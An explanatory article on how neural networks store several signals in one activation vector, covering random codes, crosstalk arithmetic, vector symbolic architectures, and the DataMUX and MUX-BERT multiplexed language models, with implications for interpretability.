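# How neural networks carry several inputs in one set of activations, and what this means for interpretability

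## What does it mean for a network to carry several signals at once?

In neural network research, superposition means storing several signals as a sum in one vector (a list of numbers). Researchers use the term whether the signals are separate inputs, tasks, properties of one input, or whole sets of weights. Multiplexing is the deliberate superposition of inputs, in which a network receives N inputs mixed into a vector the size of a single input and returns a separate answer for each. In every case, the difficulty is recovering one signal from the sum without too much interference from the others.

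### Vectors, layers and readouts

A neural network turns an image or a sentence into numbers and transforms them in stages called layers. The list of d numbers that a layer produces for one input is an activation vector, and each place in the list is a neuron. A language model has one such vector at each layer for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. A typical layer multiplies the incoming vector by a table of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and adds a constant to each result. It then applies a nonlinearity to each result. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also add each layer's output to a running total, so even for a single input, the vector at a late layer is a sum of many contributions.

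In the multiplication step, each neuron takes the inner product of the incoming vector with its own weights. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. For vectors of length one, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A linear readout also takes an inner product, but with a chosen direction, and treats the result as the value of a signal. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that a neuron in the next layer can access a signal stored along a direction in a single step.

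The obvious way to store two numbers, say 3 and 2, in a layer with two neurons is to give each number its own neuron, so that the activation vector is (3, 2). Taking the dot product of this vector with (1, 0) recovers the 3, and taking it with (0, 1) recovers the 2.

If we now turn both directions by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Three times the first plus twice the second is about (0.71, 3.54), so neither neuron's activation is 3 or 2 any more. We can still read out both values because the two directions are still at right angles. The inner product of the stored vector with the first direction is 3, and with the second it is 2.

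When the two directions are not perpendicular, reading one number also picks up part of the other. Suppose the first direction is still (1, 0) and the second is 60 degrees away, at (0.5, 0.87). Storing 3 along the first and 2 along the second gives (4, 1.73). Reading along the first direction then gives 4 instead of 3. The extra 1 is crosstalk, which equals the other number, 2, times the inner product of the two directions, 0.5. Reading along the second direction gives 3.5 instead of 2, because the crosstalk there is 3 times 0.5. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits any linear readout into the wanted signal and a crosstalk term, which is the sum of all the other stored values, each multiplied by the overlap between its direction and the readout direction. Some papers call this term interference.

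Two signals stored in two dimensions can still be recovered by reading along different directions from the ones used to store them. The vector (1, −0.58) is at right angles to the second direction, so its inner product with (4, 1.73) gives the first signal, 3, up to rounding. This method needs at least as many dimensions as signals. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens with fewer dimensions, using three colours in a plane. Red, green and blue each get a direction, 120 degrees apart, and each colour is a weighted sum of these directions. A dark red made of one third red and nothing else lands on (1/3, 0), and so does a salmon made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue. No readout can tell the two apart, because their vectors are identical. If each colour may contain at most two of the three primaries, the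 vector becomes unambiguous again, but salmon and white are no longer available. Signals are called sparse when only a few are active at a time, and much of the theory of superposition depends on that restriction.

### Four things that papers call superposition

First, the signals can be separate inputs. In *DataMUX*, Murahari, Jimenez and colleagues (2022) average up to 40 sentences into one sequence of vectors, run a language model on it once and get a classification for each sentence.

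In the second sense of "superposition", a network carries several tasks or hypotheses at once. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) prompted Llama-3 70B with worked additions whose answers were in different languages. Given the query "91 + 83", the model assigned substantial probability to the correct sum in more than one language. Work on reasoning uses the word in a related sense, to describe one activation vector that holds several candidate next steps. In *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), for instance, a network searches a graph, and its intermediate vector has a high inner product with the vectors of all the nodes it could have reached so far.

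The third concerns features, the properties of an input that a network represents. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were rarely active, the network gave each one its own direction, and the five directions formed a pentagon.

The fourth concerns models that share one set of weights. In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) trained the shared weights on fifty image tasks in a row, using a random vector for each task as the key to that task's model.

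These are four separate findings. In multiplexing, the designer picks the codes, all N inputs are present every time, and the network must produce an answer for each. In an ordinary trained model, training determines the feature directions, and researchers usually assume that only a few features are active on any input. With summed weights, the user normally supplies one key to retrieve one model. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) describes an attempt to do this without a key. It adds together small weight updates made for different pretrained models and applies the same sum to all of them, on the hypothesis that each model responds mainly to its own update.

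The task sense is the loosest. Xiong and colleagues distinguish it from feature superposition because it shows most clearly in a model's final output. A model that spreads probability over several answers may be summing tasks inside one activation vector, but confirming this requires measuring the vector. Some uses of the term fit none of the four senses well. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) describes superposition in parameter space, where several learned algorithms share the same few directions along which the weights moved in training. Because usage varies, it helps to check what is being added to what in each paper.

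### Batching and multiplexing

Networks already process many inputs at a time by batching. A batch of N inputs is a stack of N vectors, one row for each input. The same weights act on every row, and during normal use one row does not affect the output for another. The amount of arithmetic and memory needed grows with N.

Multiplexing puts the N inputs into one row. In the scheme of Murahari and colleagues, each input first goes through a fixed transformation of its own, and the average of the results is the vector that the network processes:

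mixed vector = (1/N) × (φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φ_N(x_N))

Here x₁ is the first input and φ₁ is the transformation for the first place. After the network runs, a demultiplexing step turns its single output vector back into N vectors, one for each input. Multiplexing can also be combined with batching. Murahari and colleagues give the example of 1,280 inputs combined into 32 mixtures of 40, which the network processes as a batch of 32.

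Inputs are transformed before they are added because addition ignores order. The average of inputs A and B is the same vector as the average of B and A, so even a network that recovered both could not match each answer to its place. Murahari and colleagues make this point about mixup, a training method that blends examples without marking them and so cannot return an answer for each one. A signal's code is the vector or matrix that marks it before the addition. Other papers call it a key or a context. Applying the code is called binding, and undoing it is called unbinding. Each of the N places has its own code and is called a channel.

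### Time, frequency and code

The word multiplexing comes from telegraphy, where engineers began putting several messages on one wire in the 1870s. Telephone and radio engineers faced the same problem, and three of their solutions are useful here.

Under time division, senders take turns in short slots, so the line carries only one signal at a time. Under frequency division, they all transmit at once, each in its own band, and a receiver selects the band it wants, as a cable television set does. Running inputs through a network one after another is time division. Giving each of N inputs its own block of neurons resembles frequency division, and it leaves each input with only d/N of the network's d neurons.

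In code division, which third-generation mobile phones use, all the phones transmit at the same time over the whole band, and the receiver separates their signals using a different code for each phone. Suppose phone A has the code (1, 1), phone B has the code (1, −1), and each sends a single +1 or −1. To send +1, phone A transmits its code, (1, 1). To send −1, phone B transmits its code with the signs reversed, (−1, 1). The aerial picks up the sum, (0, 2). The receiver takes the inner product of this sum with each code, which gives 2 for A and −2 for B, then divides by the code length, 2, to recover the original +1 and −1.

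This is the 45-degree example again. Both signals are spread over both places, and they can be separated because their codes are at right angles. Two places have room for only two such codes, and d places have room for d. Additional senders must use codes that are only nearly at right angles, which causes some crosstalk. Most multiplexing methods for neural networks draw on this scheme, usually with long random codes.

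The comparison with radio fails in one respect, because air does little to signals beyond adding them, whereas a network goes on to compute with the sum. Applying a nonlinear function to a sum generally gives a different result from applying it to each signal and adding the results. For example, ReLU turns 3 into 3 and −2 into 0, which add up to 3, but applied to the sum of 3 and −2, it gives 1. So even if signals are encoded in a way that makes them separable at the input, they may not be separable at the output.

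### How a mixture misleads its reader

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing by examining its internal values. This is harder when a neuron has several meanings or an activation vector represents several inputs, so researchers may be tempted to assume one meaning per neuron and one input per vector.

In the 45-degree example, the second neuron held 3.54, which is 0.71 times the sum of the two stored numbers. Someone who varied only the first number would see the neuron's value rise and fall with it and might label the neuron as representing that number, but the label would fail once the second number changed. Neurons that respond to several unrelated properties are called polysemantic, and they are common in language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add to the definition the condition that changing the neuron's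 value must also change the behaviour associated with each property. This causal condition is sensible because patterns in what excites a neuron are easy to find. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 test by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which the inputs that most excited randomly chosen directions looked about as coherent as those that most excited neurons.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The 45-degree layer has two polysemantic neurons, but its directions don't overlap. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by directions rather than neurons. Barez and colleagues also cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that polysemantic neurons arose even when there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

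Linear readouts can also mislead us about how a network represents information. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes several ways to represent coloured shapes with neurons that are either on or off. If there is one neuron for each combination of colour and shape, a linear readout can detect "red" by adding up the neurons for red shapes, even though the network has no separate feature for red. At the other extreme, four neurons can distinguish sixteen coloured shapes, just as four bits can distinguish sixteen numbers. A linear readout then can't detect most individual colours and shapes, even though the activations contain all the information needed to identify them.

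The second assumption also fails when inputs are multiplexed. If a vector holds forty film reviews, asking whether it represents a favourable review makes no sense unless we specify the channel. Experimenters who multiplex inputs know the inputs and the codes, so they can check a readout against them, but researchers studying an ordinary language model have no such check. Barez and colleagues still class feature superposition in large models as a hypothesis, partly because methods designed to separate superposed features can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

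## How do fixed random codes keep summed signals separable?

In d dimensions, only d codes can be at exact right angles to each other, but an enormous number can be nearly at right angles. Multiplexing with random codes relies on this. Codes picked at random, without looking at the data or comparing them with each other, almost always overlap very little if they have enough entries.

### Why long random vectors are nearly at right angles

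Suppose we make two codes with d entries each by tossing a coin for every entry, writing +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Their inner product gains 1 wherever the signs agree and loses 1 wherever they differ, so it is a random walk of d steps. Its average is 0, and its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is √d. Dividing the inner product by d gives the cosine of the angle between the codes, so the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d.

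The cosine similarity between two random codes typically has a size of about 0.5 when each code has 4 entries, so the codes often overlap badly. With 768 entries it falls to about 0.036, and the angle between two codes is typically within about 2 degrees of a right angle.

Edmonds (2024), in *Random Superposition*, makes the same calculation for vectors whose entries follow a bell curve, then estimates how many such vectors can share a space with little overlap. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than some limit δ shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions d grows, so the number of vectors can grow exponentially before such a pair becomes likely. By this argument, about e^(δ²d/4) random vectors will probably all have pairwise cosines within δ of zero. For 30,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, δ is 0.23, and probably none of the roughly 450 million pairs exceeds that limit. Doubling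 the dimensions at the same δ squares the number of vectors, to 900 million.

### Binding and unbinding

With sign codes, binding a signal means multiplying it by its code, entry by entry. Let x₁ to x_N be the signals, each a vector of d numbers, and a₁ to a_N their codes. The stored sum is

s = a₁ ⊙ x₁ + a₂ ⊙ x₂ + … + a_N ⊙ x_N

where ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. The same code also undoes the binding, because +1 and −1 both have a square of 1. Multiplying the sum by the first code gives

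a₁ ⊙ s = x₁ + (a₁ ⊙ a₂ ⊙ x₂ + … + a₁ ⊙ a_N ⊙ x_N)

Multiplying the sum by the first signal's code recovers that signal intact, plus crosstalk from the others. The product of two random sign codes is another random sign code, so every other signal is still there, with its signs scrambled.

An example with two four-entry signals shows how large the crosstalk can be. Let x₁ be (2, 0, 1, 3) with the code (1, 1, −1, −1), and x₂ be (1, 4, 0, 2) with the code (1, −1, 1, −1). After binding, they become (2, 0, −1, −3) and (1, −4, 0, −2), which add up to (3, −4, −1, −5). Unbinding with the first code gives (3, −4, 1, 5). Only the third entry matches x₁, because x₂ happens to be zero there.

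If the signals can take any values, even a better decoder could not recover them exactly, because the sum has only d numbers and the N signals together have N times d. Different signals can therefore produce the same sum, as x₁ = (3, 0, 1, 3) and x₂ = (0, 4, 0, 2) would also give (3, −4, −1, −5). With 20 signals of equal length, the crosstalk left after unbinding is typically more than four times as long as the signal.

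This happens even though the two codes in the example are exactly at right angles. Right angles were enough for the mobile phones in the previous section because each phone sent a single number, which its code repeated in every place. Here a channel carries a different number in each place. The pluses and minuses in a₁ ⊙ a₂ still balance, but each multiplies a different entry of x₂, so the products no longer cancel.

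### Picking the right item from a list

The receiver can retrieve a signal when each signal comes from a known, limited list, such as the word vectors of a vocabulary. It unbinds the sum with a₁, takes the inner product of the result with every item on the list, and picks the item with the highest score.

Suppose all the items have length one. The true item then scores 1 plus crosstalk. A unit vector with d entries of similar size has entries of about 1/√d, so another signal contributes d products of about 1/d each, with random signs. Their sum has a variance of d × 1/d², or 1/d. The N − 1 other signals together give a variance of (N − 1)/d, and the crosstalk in the score has a standard deviation of

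√((N − 1)/d)

The unbound vector is mostly crosstalk, but the crosstalk spreads over all d dimensions, and the score picks up only the part along one of them. A wrong item scores 0 on average. Its standard deviation is slightly larger, at √(N/d), because the true signal is also crosstalk for that item. *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2018) derives both variances as part of a general theory of random codes.

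The length of the list matters because the true item must score higher than every wrong one, and the highest of 30,000 draws from a bell curve is usually about 4 standard deviations above the average. The table below gives figures for vectors of 768 numbers, the size Murahari and colleagues used for their main language model, and a list of 30,000 items, roughly the vocabulary size of a small language model.

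| Signals in the sum (N) | Crosstalk in the true score (standard deviation) | Typical best wrong score | How often the true item wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.46 | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.65 | about 98% |
| 40 | 0.23 | 0.91 | about 60% |
| 80 | 0.32 | 1.29 | about 16% |

The last column comes from Frady and colleagues' accuracy formula, which takes each possible score of the true item and calculates the chance that all the wrong items score lower. With 20 signals, the true item's score has to drop by about two standard deviations before a wrong item overtakes it. With 40, it has to drop by only 0.09 standard deviations, which is common, so the error rate rises from about 2% to about 40%. The length of the list also matters a lot. If it had 27 items instead of 30,000, the same sum of 40 signals would give the right answer about 98% of the time.

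These figures assume that the crosstalk follows a bell curve. *MIMONets* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2023) proves a weaker bound without that assumption. The probability that a score is wrong by more than a fraction α is at most roughly 2 × exp(−dα²c²/(2(N − 1))), where c is the cosine between the stored signal and the item the receiver compares it with. For an exact match among 20 signals in 768 dimensions, the score has at most a 1.3% chance of being off by more than half. If the stored signal only resembles the item, with a cosine of 0.5, the same guarantee requires four times as many dimensions.

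### Real embeddings and trained decoders

The worked example assumes that the items are unrelated, which is untrue of word vectors. If a word has a near-synonym at a cosine of 0.9, their average scores differ by only 0.1. Much of the crosstalk shifts both scores together, which limits the damage, but with 20 signals the difference between the scores still has a standard deviation of 0.07. The synonym then outscores the correct word about 8% of the time, and about 16% of the time with 40 signals. With 20 signals, a single unrelated word would outscore it about three times in a million. Most confusions should therefore be between close neighbours, and how much that matters depends on the task.

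The example also assumes that no entry is much larger than the rest. If one entry accounted for half of every item's squared length, each additional signal would raise or lower the score by 0.5 through that entry alone, regardless of the number of dimensions. A sign code can flip the sign of a large entry but can't move it to another position. The exact form of the bound by Menet and colleagues reflects this, because it depends on how much the positions of different signals' large entries overlap.

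Trained decoders can do better than the 60% in the table, which is a limit of simple scoring. Murahari and colleagues trained models that recovered nearly every token from mixtures of up to 20. A trained decoder can use the neighbouring words, or its estimates of the other channels, instead of scoring each item separately. The sum can in principle hold enough information for a better decoder to use, since choosing 40 items from a list of 30,000 takes about 595 bits, which fits in 768 real numbers.

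### From tensor products to vector symbolic architectures

These codes are about three decades older than multiplexed networks, and researchers first wanted them for a different purpose. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) traces them to the "superposition catastrophe", a problem that critics of neural networks raised in the 1980s. If a network represents a scene by adding up vectors for its parts, then a red square with a blue circle and a red circle with a blue square both give red + square + blue + circle.

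Paul Smolensky's 1990 tensor product representation solves this by binding each colour to its shape with an outer product, a table of every entry of one vector multiplied by every entry of the other. Unbinding can be exact, but the table for two vectors of length d has d² entries, and binding three vectors takes d³.

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, which date from 1991, use circular convolution to compress the table back into d numbers. This introduces noise, so Plate added a clean-up step that compares the noisy result with a stored list and returns the closest item. The scoring procedure above uses the same idea.

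Other researchers soon found more ways to bind vectors without making them longer. Pentti Kanerva's binary spatter codes, from the mid-1990s, combine strings of bits with an exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. Ross Gayler's Multiply-Add-Permute, from 1998, in its usual form multiplies sign vectors, as in the formulas above. Gayler named the whole family vector symbolic architectures in 2003, and Kanerva named it hyperdimensional computing in 2009.

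In these systems the code usually has a meaning. The scene with the red square becomes red ⊙ square + blue ⊙ circle. Multiplying this sum by the vector for red gives square plus noise, and multiplying it by the vector for square likewise recovers red. In multiplexing, the code only marks a channel, and nobody needs to recover it. Menet and colleagues took their codes directly from this tradition and applied them to signals that then pass through nonlinear networks.

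### Elementwise products, orthogonal matrices and circular convolution

Each of these bindings is equivalent to multiplying the signal by a matrix, and the choice of matrix determines the computing resources the code needs and which signals it works well for.

An elementwise product needs the least storage and computation, with d numbers per channel and d multiplications to apply them. Its weakness, as described above, is that large entries stay where they are. Murahari and colleagues also use elementwise codes, but draw the entries from a normal distribution instead of using signs. Multiplying by such a code a second time does not restore the signal exactly, because each entry ends up scaled by the square of the code's entry. Dividing by the code would restore it, but would also magnify the crosstalk wherever the code has an entry close to zero. This matters less for Murahari and colleagues,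 who train the decoder and never apply an explicit inverse.

A random orthogonal matrix rotates the whole vector, sometimes with a reflection. It preserves lengths and angles, and its transpose (the matrix with rows and columns exchanged) undoes it exactly. The rotation also spreads a large entry across all d coordinates, so two signals with independent random rotations overlap by about 1/√d, even if they were identical before. Each channel needs d² numbers, which for 768 dimensions is 589,824 instead of 768.

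Spreading can also do harm. Convolutional networks depend on neighbouring pixels staying together in the input vector, where a number's position records the pixel's location. When Murahari and colleagues multiplexed eight images of handwritten digits with orthogonal codes, a convolutional network classified about 56% of them correctly. A plain multilayer network, which doesn't use pixels' positions relative to each other, got about 78% right, compared with about 95% without multiplexing.

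Circular convolution lies between the two, since it mixes all the entries of the signal into every entry of the result but uses a code of only d numbers. Entry j of the bound vector is the sum, over all k, of entry k of the code times entry j − k of the signal, where negative indices wrap around to the end. With an ordinary random code, unbinding is slightly noisy even for a single signal. The noise disappears if all the frequency components of the code have magnitude one, because the convolution is then an orthogonal transformation. Plate's Fourier version works directly with those components, as complex numbers, so binding is again an elementwise product. Menet and colleagues keep pixels in place by applying the convolution separately at each position in the image, which mixes only the features recorded there.

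Kleyko and colleagues also describe binding by permutation, in which the code is a fixed shuffle of the entries. One shuffle can mark every place in a sequence, because applying it once marks the first place, applying it twice marks the second, and so on.

### How much a sum can hold

Frady and colleagues studied a network that stores sequences this way. At every step, it applies one fixed orthogonal matrix to the running sum and adds the next letter's vector, so a letter from five steps ago has gone through the matrix five times. The task is to name the letter at a given position. For long sequences, they found that accuracy depends only on the list size and on √(d/N), where N is the number of stored letters. The same formula applies to sign vectors with permutations, both of Plate's systems, and random orthogonal matrices, and simulations of each closely matched it. Codes made mostly of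 zeros worked equally well until they were so sparse that some contained only zeros.

All the bindings above can hold the same number of random, unrelated items, so the choice between them depends on the resources each one needs and on the structure of the data.

*A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) seems to disagree. It reports how many dimensions each system needed to recover items from a list of 1,000 random vectors, and Plate's Fourier version and a family of sparse binary codes needed the fewest. But each dimension in the Fourier version is a complex number, which takes two real numbers to store. Frady and colleagues count it as two dimensions, while the comparison counts it as one and warns that memory per dimension differs between systems. This difference in counting may explain part of the Fourier version's apparent advantage.

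Researchers usually measure capacity in bits per neuron. According to Frady and colleagues, Plate estimated in 1993 that random codes could store at least 0.16 bits per neuron, and that total capacity grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Their own theory gives nearly 0.4 bits per neuron for an alphabet of 27 symbols, and over 0.5 for very long lists.

However, the maximum comes at a point where many of the answers are wrong. In the example with 768 dimensions and 30,000 items, a sum of 40 signals yields about 0.41 bits per neuron and a sum of 20 yields about 0.38, so the larger sum delivers slightly more information while getting two answers in five wrong. A system that has to be right on every channel should stay well below capacity. For low error rates Frady and colleagues derive a simple rule:

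d/N ≈ 4 × (ln(list size − 1) − ln(2 × error rate))

With 768 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the rule allows about 27 signals if each comes from a list of 27 symbols, or 13 if each comes from a list of 30,000. The number of signals depends on the list's length only through its logarithm, so making the list a thousand times longer roughly halves the number here. The rule somewhat underestimates the number for long lists.

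*Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2023) adds proofs that hold for a finite number of dimensions. For sign codes in which a rotation marks the position, it proves that comparisons between sums stay accurate to within a fraction ε if the number of dimensions grows in proportion to 1/ε², up to a logarithmic factor. Halving the error takes about four times as many dimensions. The bound on the number of dimensions also grows with the square of the number of positions that share an item. Real text constantly repeats common words, but the usual assumption of unrelated random signals ignores this repetition.

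Better readouts can raise these limits. Frady and colleagues test one that corrects for the overlaps between the stored directions, as the tilted readout did in the previous section's two-dimensional example. It helps most when there are no more numbers to recover than neurons. Multiplexing N signals of d numbers each exceeds that limit as soon as N is 2, so this correction can't recover arbitrary inputs. For items from a known list, Kleyko and colleagues report decoders that go beyond simple scoring and reach 1.2 to 1.4 bits per entry. The 40 signals in the example come to only 0.77 bits per entry, which again suggests that the sum itself doesn't limit retrieval there.

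The theory also covers channels that are often empty. If each channel holds a signal only with probability p, crosstalk grows with N × p instead of N, so a sum can have many more channels than if all were in use. Frady and colleagues warn that their formula is too optimistic when signals are extremely rare and sequences are very long. Researchers treat that case with methods from compressed sensing.

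### No codes, fixed codes and learned codes

With identity codes, which leave every signal unchanged, the network receives the plain sum x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N. All N stored items still stand out from the rest of the list when scored, but they do so equally in every channel, so the scores show which items are present and not where each belongs. A stronger network cannot fix this, because the sum is the same whatever order the inputs are in. Murahari and colleagues tested this case on handwritten digits, and accuracy fell roughly as 1/N, about what a network would get by assigning the right answers to the channels at random. The same problem arises between any two channels that share a code.

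Almost any set of different random codes removes this ambiguity. Fixed codes need no training data, and a program can regenerate them from a random seed instead of storing them. The decoder also doesn't have to adapt to changing codes during training. The probability bounds hold for any signals chosen independently of the codes. If training adjusts the codes to the data, they lose this independence, and the bounds are no longer guaranteed to hold.

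Fixed codes cannot use the structure of the data. A random code treats all directions alike, but real signals often vary mainly along a few directions, which a learned code could keep apart. Some of this benefit is available without learning. In the digit experiments, Murahari and colleagues replaced the orthogonal matrices with low-rank ones, each of which maps its input into a smaller subspace. This reduced the overlap between channels and improved accuracy by about 5% with eight inputs, though each low-rank matrix also discards part of its input.

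Menet and colleagues can either freeze their image networks' binding codes after drawing them at random, or train them with a penalty that grows when two codes point in similar directions or when a code's length moves away from one. The penalty acts only on the codes, and codes at exact right angles can still leave crosstalk between the signals, as the example with four entries showed. In both cases, they learn the unbinding separately, as a matrix for each channel at the end of the network. Murahari and colleagues also fix the codes at the input and rely on training to separate the signals.

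## Can a language model answer many mixed inputs in one pass?

A language model can answer many mixed inputs in one pass if each answer is a label rather than a whole text and some loss of accuracy is acceptable. The first large test was DataMUX, the system by Murahari and colleagues whose random codes the last section described. It classified up to 40 sentences in one pass, but its transformer was a poor classifier even with one sentence at a time. Later researchers multiplexed much better models, which made the loss of accuracy easier to see.

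### How DataMUX mixes and separates sentences

DataMUX pads N sentences to the same length and looks up a vector of 768 numbers for every token. It then applies each sentence's code to all of that sentence's vectors and averages the resulting vectors at each position across the N sentences, so the mixture is only as long as one padded sentence.

A transformer with a standard architecture processes this sequence. Murahari and colleagues train the whole system, including the transformer's weights, end to end on mixtures. The transformer returns one vector for each position, and a demultiplexer turns each of these into N vectors, one per sentence. The same classifier then labels every sentence.

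Murahari and colleagues tried two demultiplexers. The simpler one gives each input its own small network, so the number of extra weights grows with the number of inputs. It recovered words well but made training on the tasks themselves erratic. On one task, it converged with 20 inputs but failed with 10, which should have been easier.

The other demultiplexer is a single small network shared by all channels, so it needs an input that identifies the channel to extract. To provide this, every sentence gets N extra tokens at the front. With three sentences, the first sentence's extra tokens are its own marker followed by two padding tokens. The second sentence has its marker in the middle of the three, and the third has its marker at the end. After mixing, the first position contains the first sentence's marker plus padding from the other two. The transformer's output at that position is an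 index embedding, a vector that identifies channel one. To recover the first sentence's vector at any later position, the small network takes the mixed output at that position and this index embedding. Because the transformer computes index embeddings from the mixture, they can also carry information about the particular sentences in it.

These extra tokens slow the system down. With 40 inputs, the mixture becomes 40 tokens longer, which doubles the length of a 40-token text.

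### Learning to copy first

When Murahari and colleagues simply added these layers to a transformer and trained it, the model failed to converge. They suspect that the error signals from different sentences got mixed up as they passed backwards through the network to adjust its weights.

The solution is a warm-up in which the system learns to copy its input. Given a mixture of N Wikipedia passages, it has to output the original token at each position in each passage. To save memory, training picks one passage at random for each position and checks only that passage's token. Copying requires no understanding of the text, but the system has to keep track of which passage each word came from. When training on classification begins, copying stays in the training objective with a weight of 10%.

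On the token-recovery task, models with most combinations of codes and demultiplexers recovered nearly every token from mixtures of up to 20 inputs. Murahari and colleagues treat this result as a soft upper limit for other tasks, which also require combining information across the sentence.

They also tested two other kinds of code. The first let training adjust the random codes, which made no significant difference. The second gave each sentence its own block of d/N entries by keeping only that part of its word vectors, and it failed with more than 10 inputs. With 20 inputs, each block would have only 38 of the 768 entries. Summing the inputs over the whole space therefore worked better than dividing it into blocks, at least when the division ignored what the entries contained.

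### Forty inputs and a low baseline

The main model had 12 layers and a width of 768. On a single graphics card, it processed 11 times as many examples per second as an ordinary transformer when it mixed 20 inputs, and 18 times as many when it mixed 40. Murahari and colleagues attribute the failure to reach 20 and 40 times to the extra tokens. Memory use rose to about four times the baseline with 40 inputs, and training time grew almost in proportion to the number of inputs.

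Accuracy barely changed on the easier tasks. When labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, it fell by only 2% with 40 inputs. With two or five inputs, some scores rose slightly, perhaps because mixing makes it harder for a network to memorise its training examples.

The DataMUX paper gives inconsistent figures for MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. According to the abstract, accuracy falls by less than 2 percentage points with 20 inputs and less than 4 with 40. But the body describes a drop of 10% to 15% with 40 inputs for "more difficult tasks like MNLI and NER". NER, or named entity recognition, means labelling the words that name people, places and organisations.

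Part of the difference may come from units, since the loss is in absolute points in the abstract but has no specified unit in the body. MNLI accuracy was in the low sixties without multiplexing, and the plotted results all lie between roughly 56% and 64%, so a loss of 10 to 15 points can't apply to MNLI. If the loss is relative instead, 10% of 63 is about 6 points, which is still more than the 4 in the abstract. The upper end of the range probably comes from NER, where scores started at around 80.

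A later rerun makes the abstract look optimistic. In *MUX-PLMs*, Murahari, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) retrained DataMUX with the original recipe and got 63.3% on MNLI with 2 inputs, 60.7% with 5 and 59.1% with 10, a drop of about 4 points from 2 to 10 inputs.

The low baseline is a bigger problem than the exact size of the loss. BERT, a language model of the same size, gets 84% on MNLI. Before training on MNLI, BERT had learned to fill in missing words in a large body of text, whereas the DataMUX models had only learned to copy. Always giving the most common answer scores about 35%. A model that scores in the low sixties may be relying mostly on simple cues, such as which words occur, and these might survive mixing better than the details a stronger model uses.

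Much smaller networks did almost as well. When Murahari and colleagues cut the width of an ordinary transformer from 768 to 24, its MNLI accuracy stayed at roughly 57% or more. The larger network is 32 times as wide, which makes it less surprising that 40 inputs could share it at about this level of accuracy. NER scores fell much further in the narrowest networks. The experiments show that one set of activations can carry 40 inputs through a transformer and produce a useful answer for each. They provide little evidence about whether this would work in a model that needs most of its width for one input.

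### Differences between channels and companions

Average accuracy doesn't show the differences between channels. With 40 inputs, MNLI accuracy varied by about 10 points between channels, so an input's chance of getting the right label depended partly on its place in the mixture. The spread was smaller with fewer inputs.

The vector recovered for an input could also depend on which other inputs are in the mixture. To test this, Murahari and colleagues mixed each of 10 MNLI examples with 30 different sets of other inputs, one set at a time. They plotted the 30 recovered vectors for each example in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. Each example's vectors formed a tight cluster, even with 40 inputs in the mixture, and Murahari and colleagues concluded that the other inputs have little influence.

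This test is reassuring but rather coarse. Ten examples can be easy to tell apart even if each one moves somewhat, and a small movement can change the label of an example near the boundary between two answers. Counting how often the labels changed would have been more informative.

Murahari, Deshpande and colleagues ran each test of MUX-BERT, their multiplexed BERT, with five random groupings of the inputs. Ordinary BERT scored the same every time because one input does not affect another, but MUX-BERT's scores varied. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, MUX-BERT with two inputs averaged 83.8%, and its best grouping reached 86.0%. Filling all the channels with copies of one input made performance worse, probably because such mixtures were unlike those in training.

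These effects matter if the inputs belong to different people. Murahari and colleagues warn that mixing could leak one user's data to another, and that an attacker might influence other users' results by choosing what to submit. They suggest mixing only inputs from the same user.

### Images

Mixing was harder for networks other than transformers. In the previous section's tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the plain multilayer network had only one hidden layer of 100 neurons. Each image was 20 pixels by 20, or 400 numbers, and 50 directions accounted for about 87% of the variation between images. In principle, eight images could each use 50 of the 400 dimensions and lose little information. The random codes did not use those 50 directions, which may help explain why accuracy still fell.

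For the convolutional network, Murahari and colleagues looked for codes that kept neighbouring pixels together. Rotating each image by a different angle worked for two images, but with more images, the digits overlapped too much. Sliding a different small filter over each image never gave more than two correct answers per mixture. The best codes were small convolutional networks, one per channel, which kept average accuracy above 80% with up to four images. With more than four, accuracy dropped quickly unless the mixture was several times the size of one image, which gives up part of the saving.

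### Pretraining on mixtures

The next step was to pretrain a multiplexed network in the way BERT is pretrained. MUX-BERT first learns to copy its input, then to fill in missing words in N texts at once, and finally to do a particular task. Murahari, Deshpande and colleagues also made a version based on ELECTRA, a model that learns to spot words that have been replaced.

They also changed the demultiplexer, which now uses N learned vectors, called keys, instead of computing index embeddings from extra tokens. A small network takes the mixed output and the key for one channel, and returns that channel's vector. The idea came from RSA encryption, which uses one key to lock a message and another to unlock it, though the keys here don't keep the inputs secret. Because the new method adds no tokens to the sequence, the model ran 9.8 times as fast as ordinary BERT with ten inputs, compared with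 8.4 times for DataMUX.

Their new multiplexer lets the texts exchange information before they are mixed. One transformer layer processes each text separately, and random codes mark the results. A second transformer layer then works across the N texts at each position, and the mixture is the average of its outputs. This version was most promising for labelling individual words, but the main results use the simpler mixing method from DataMUX.

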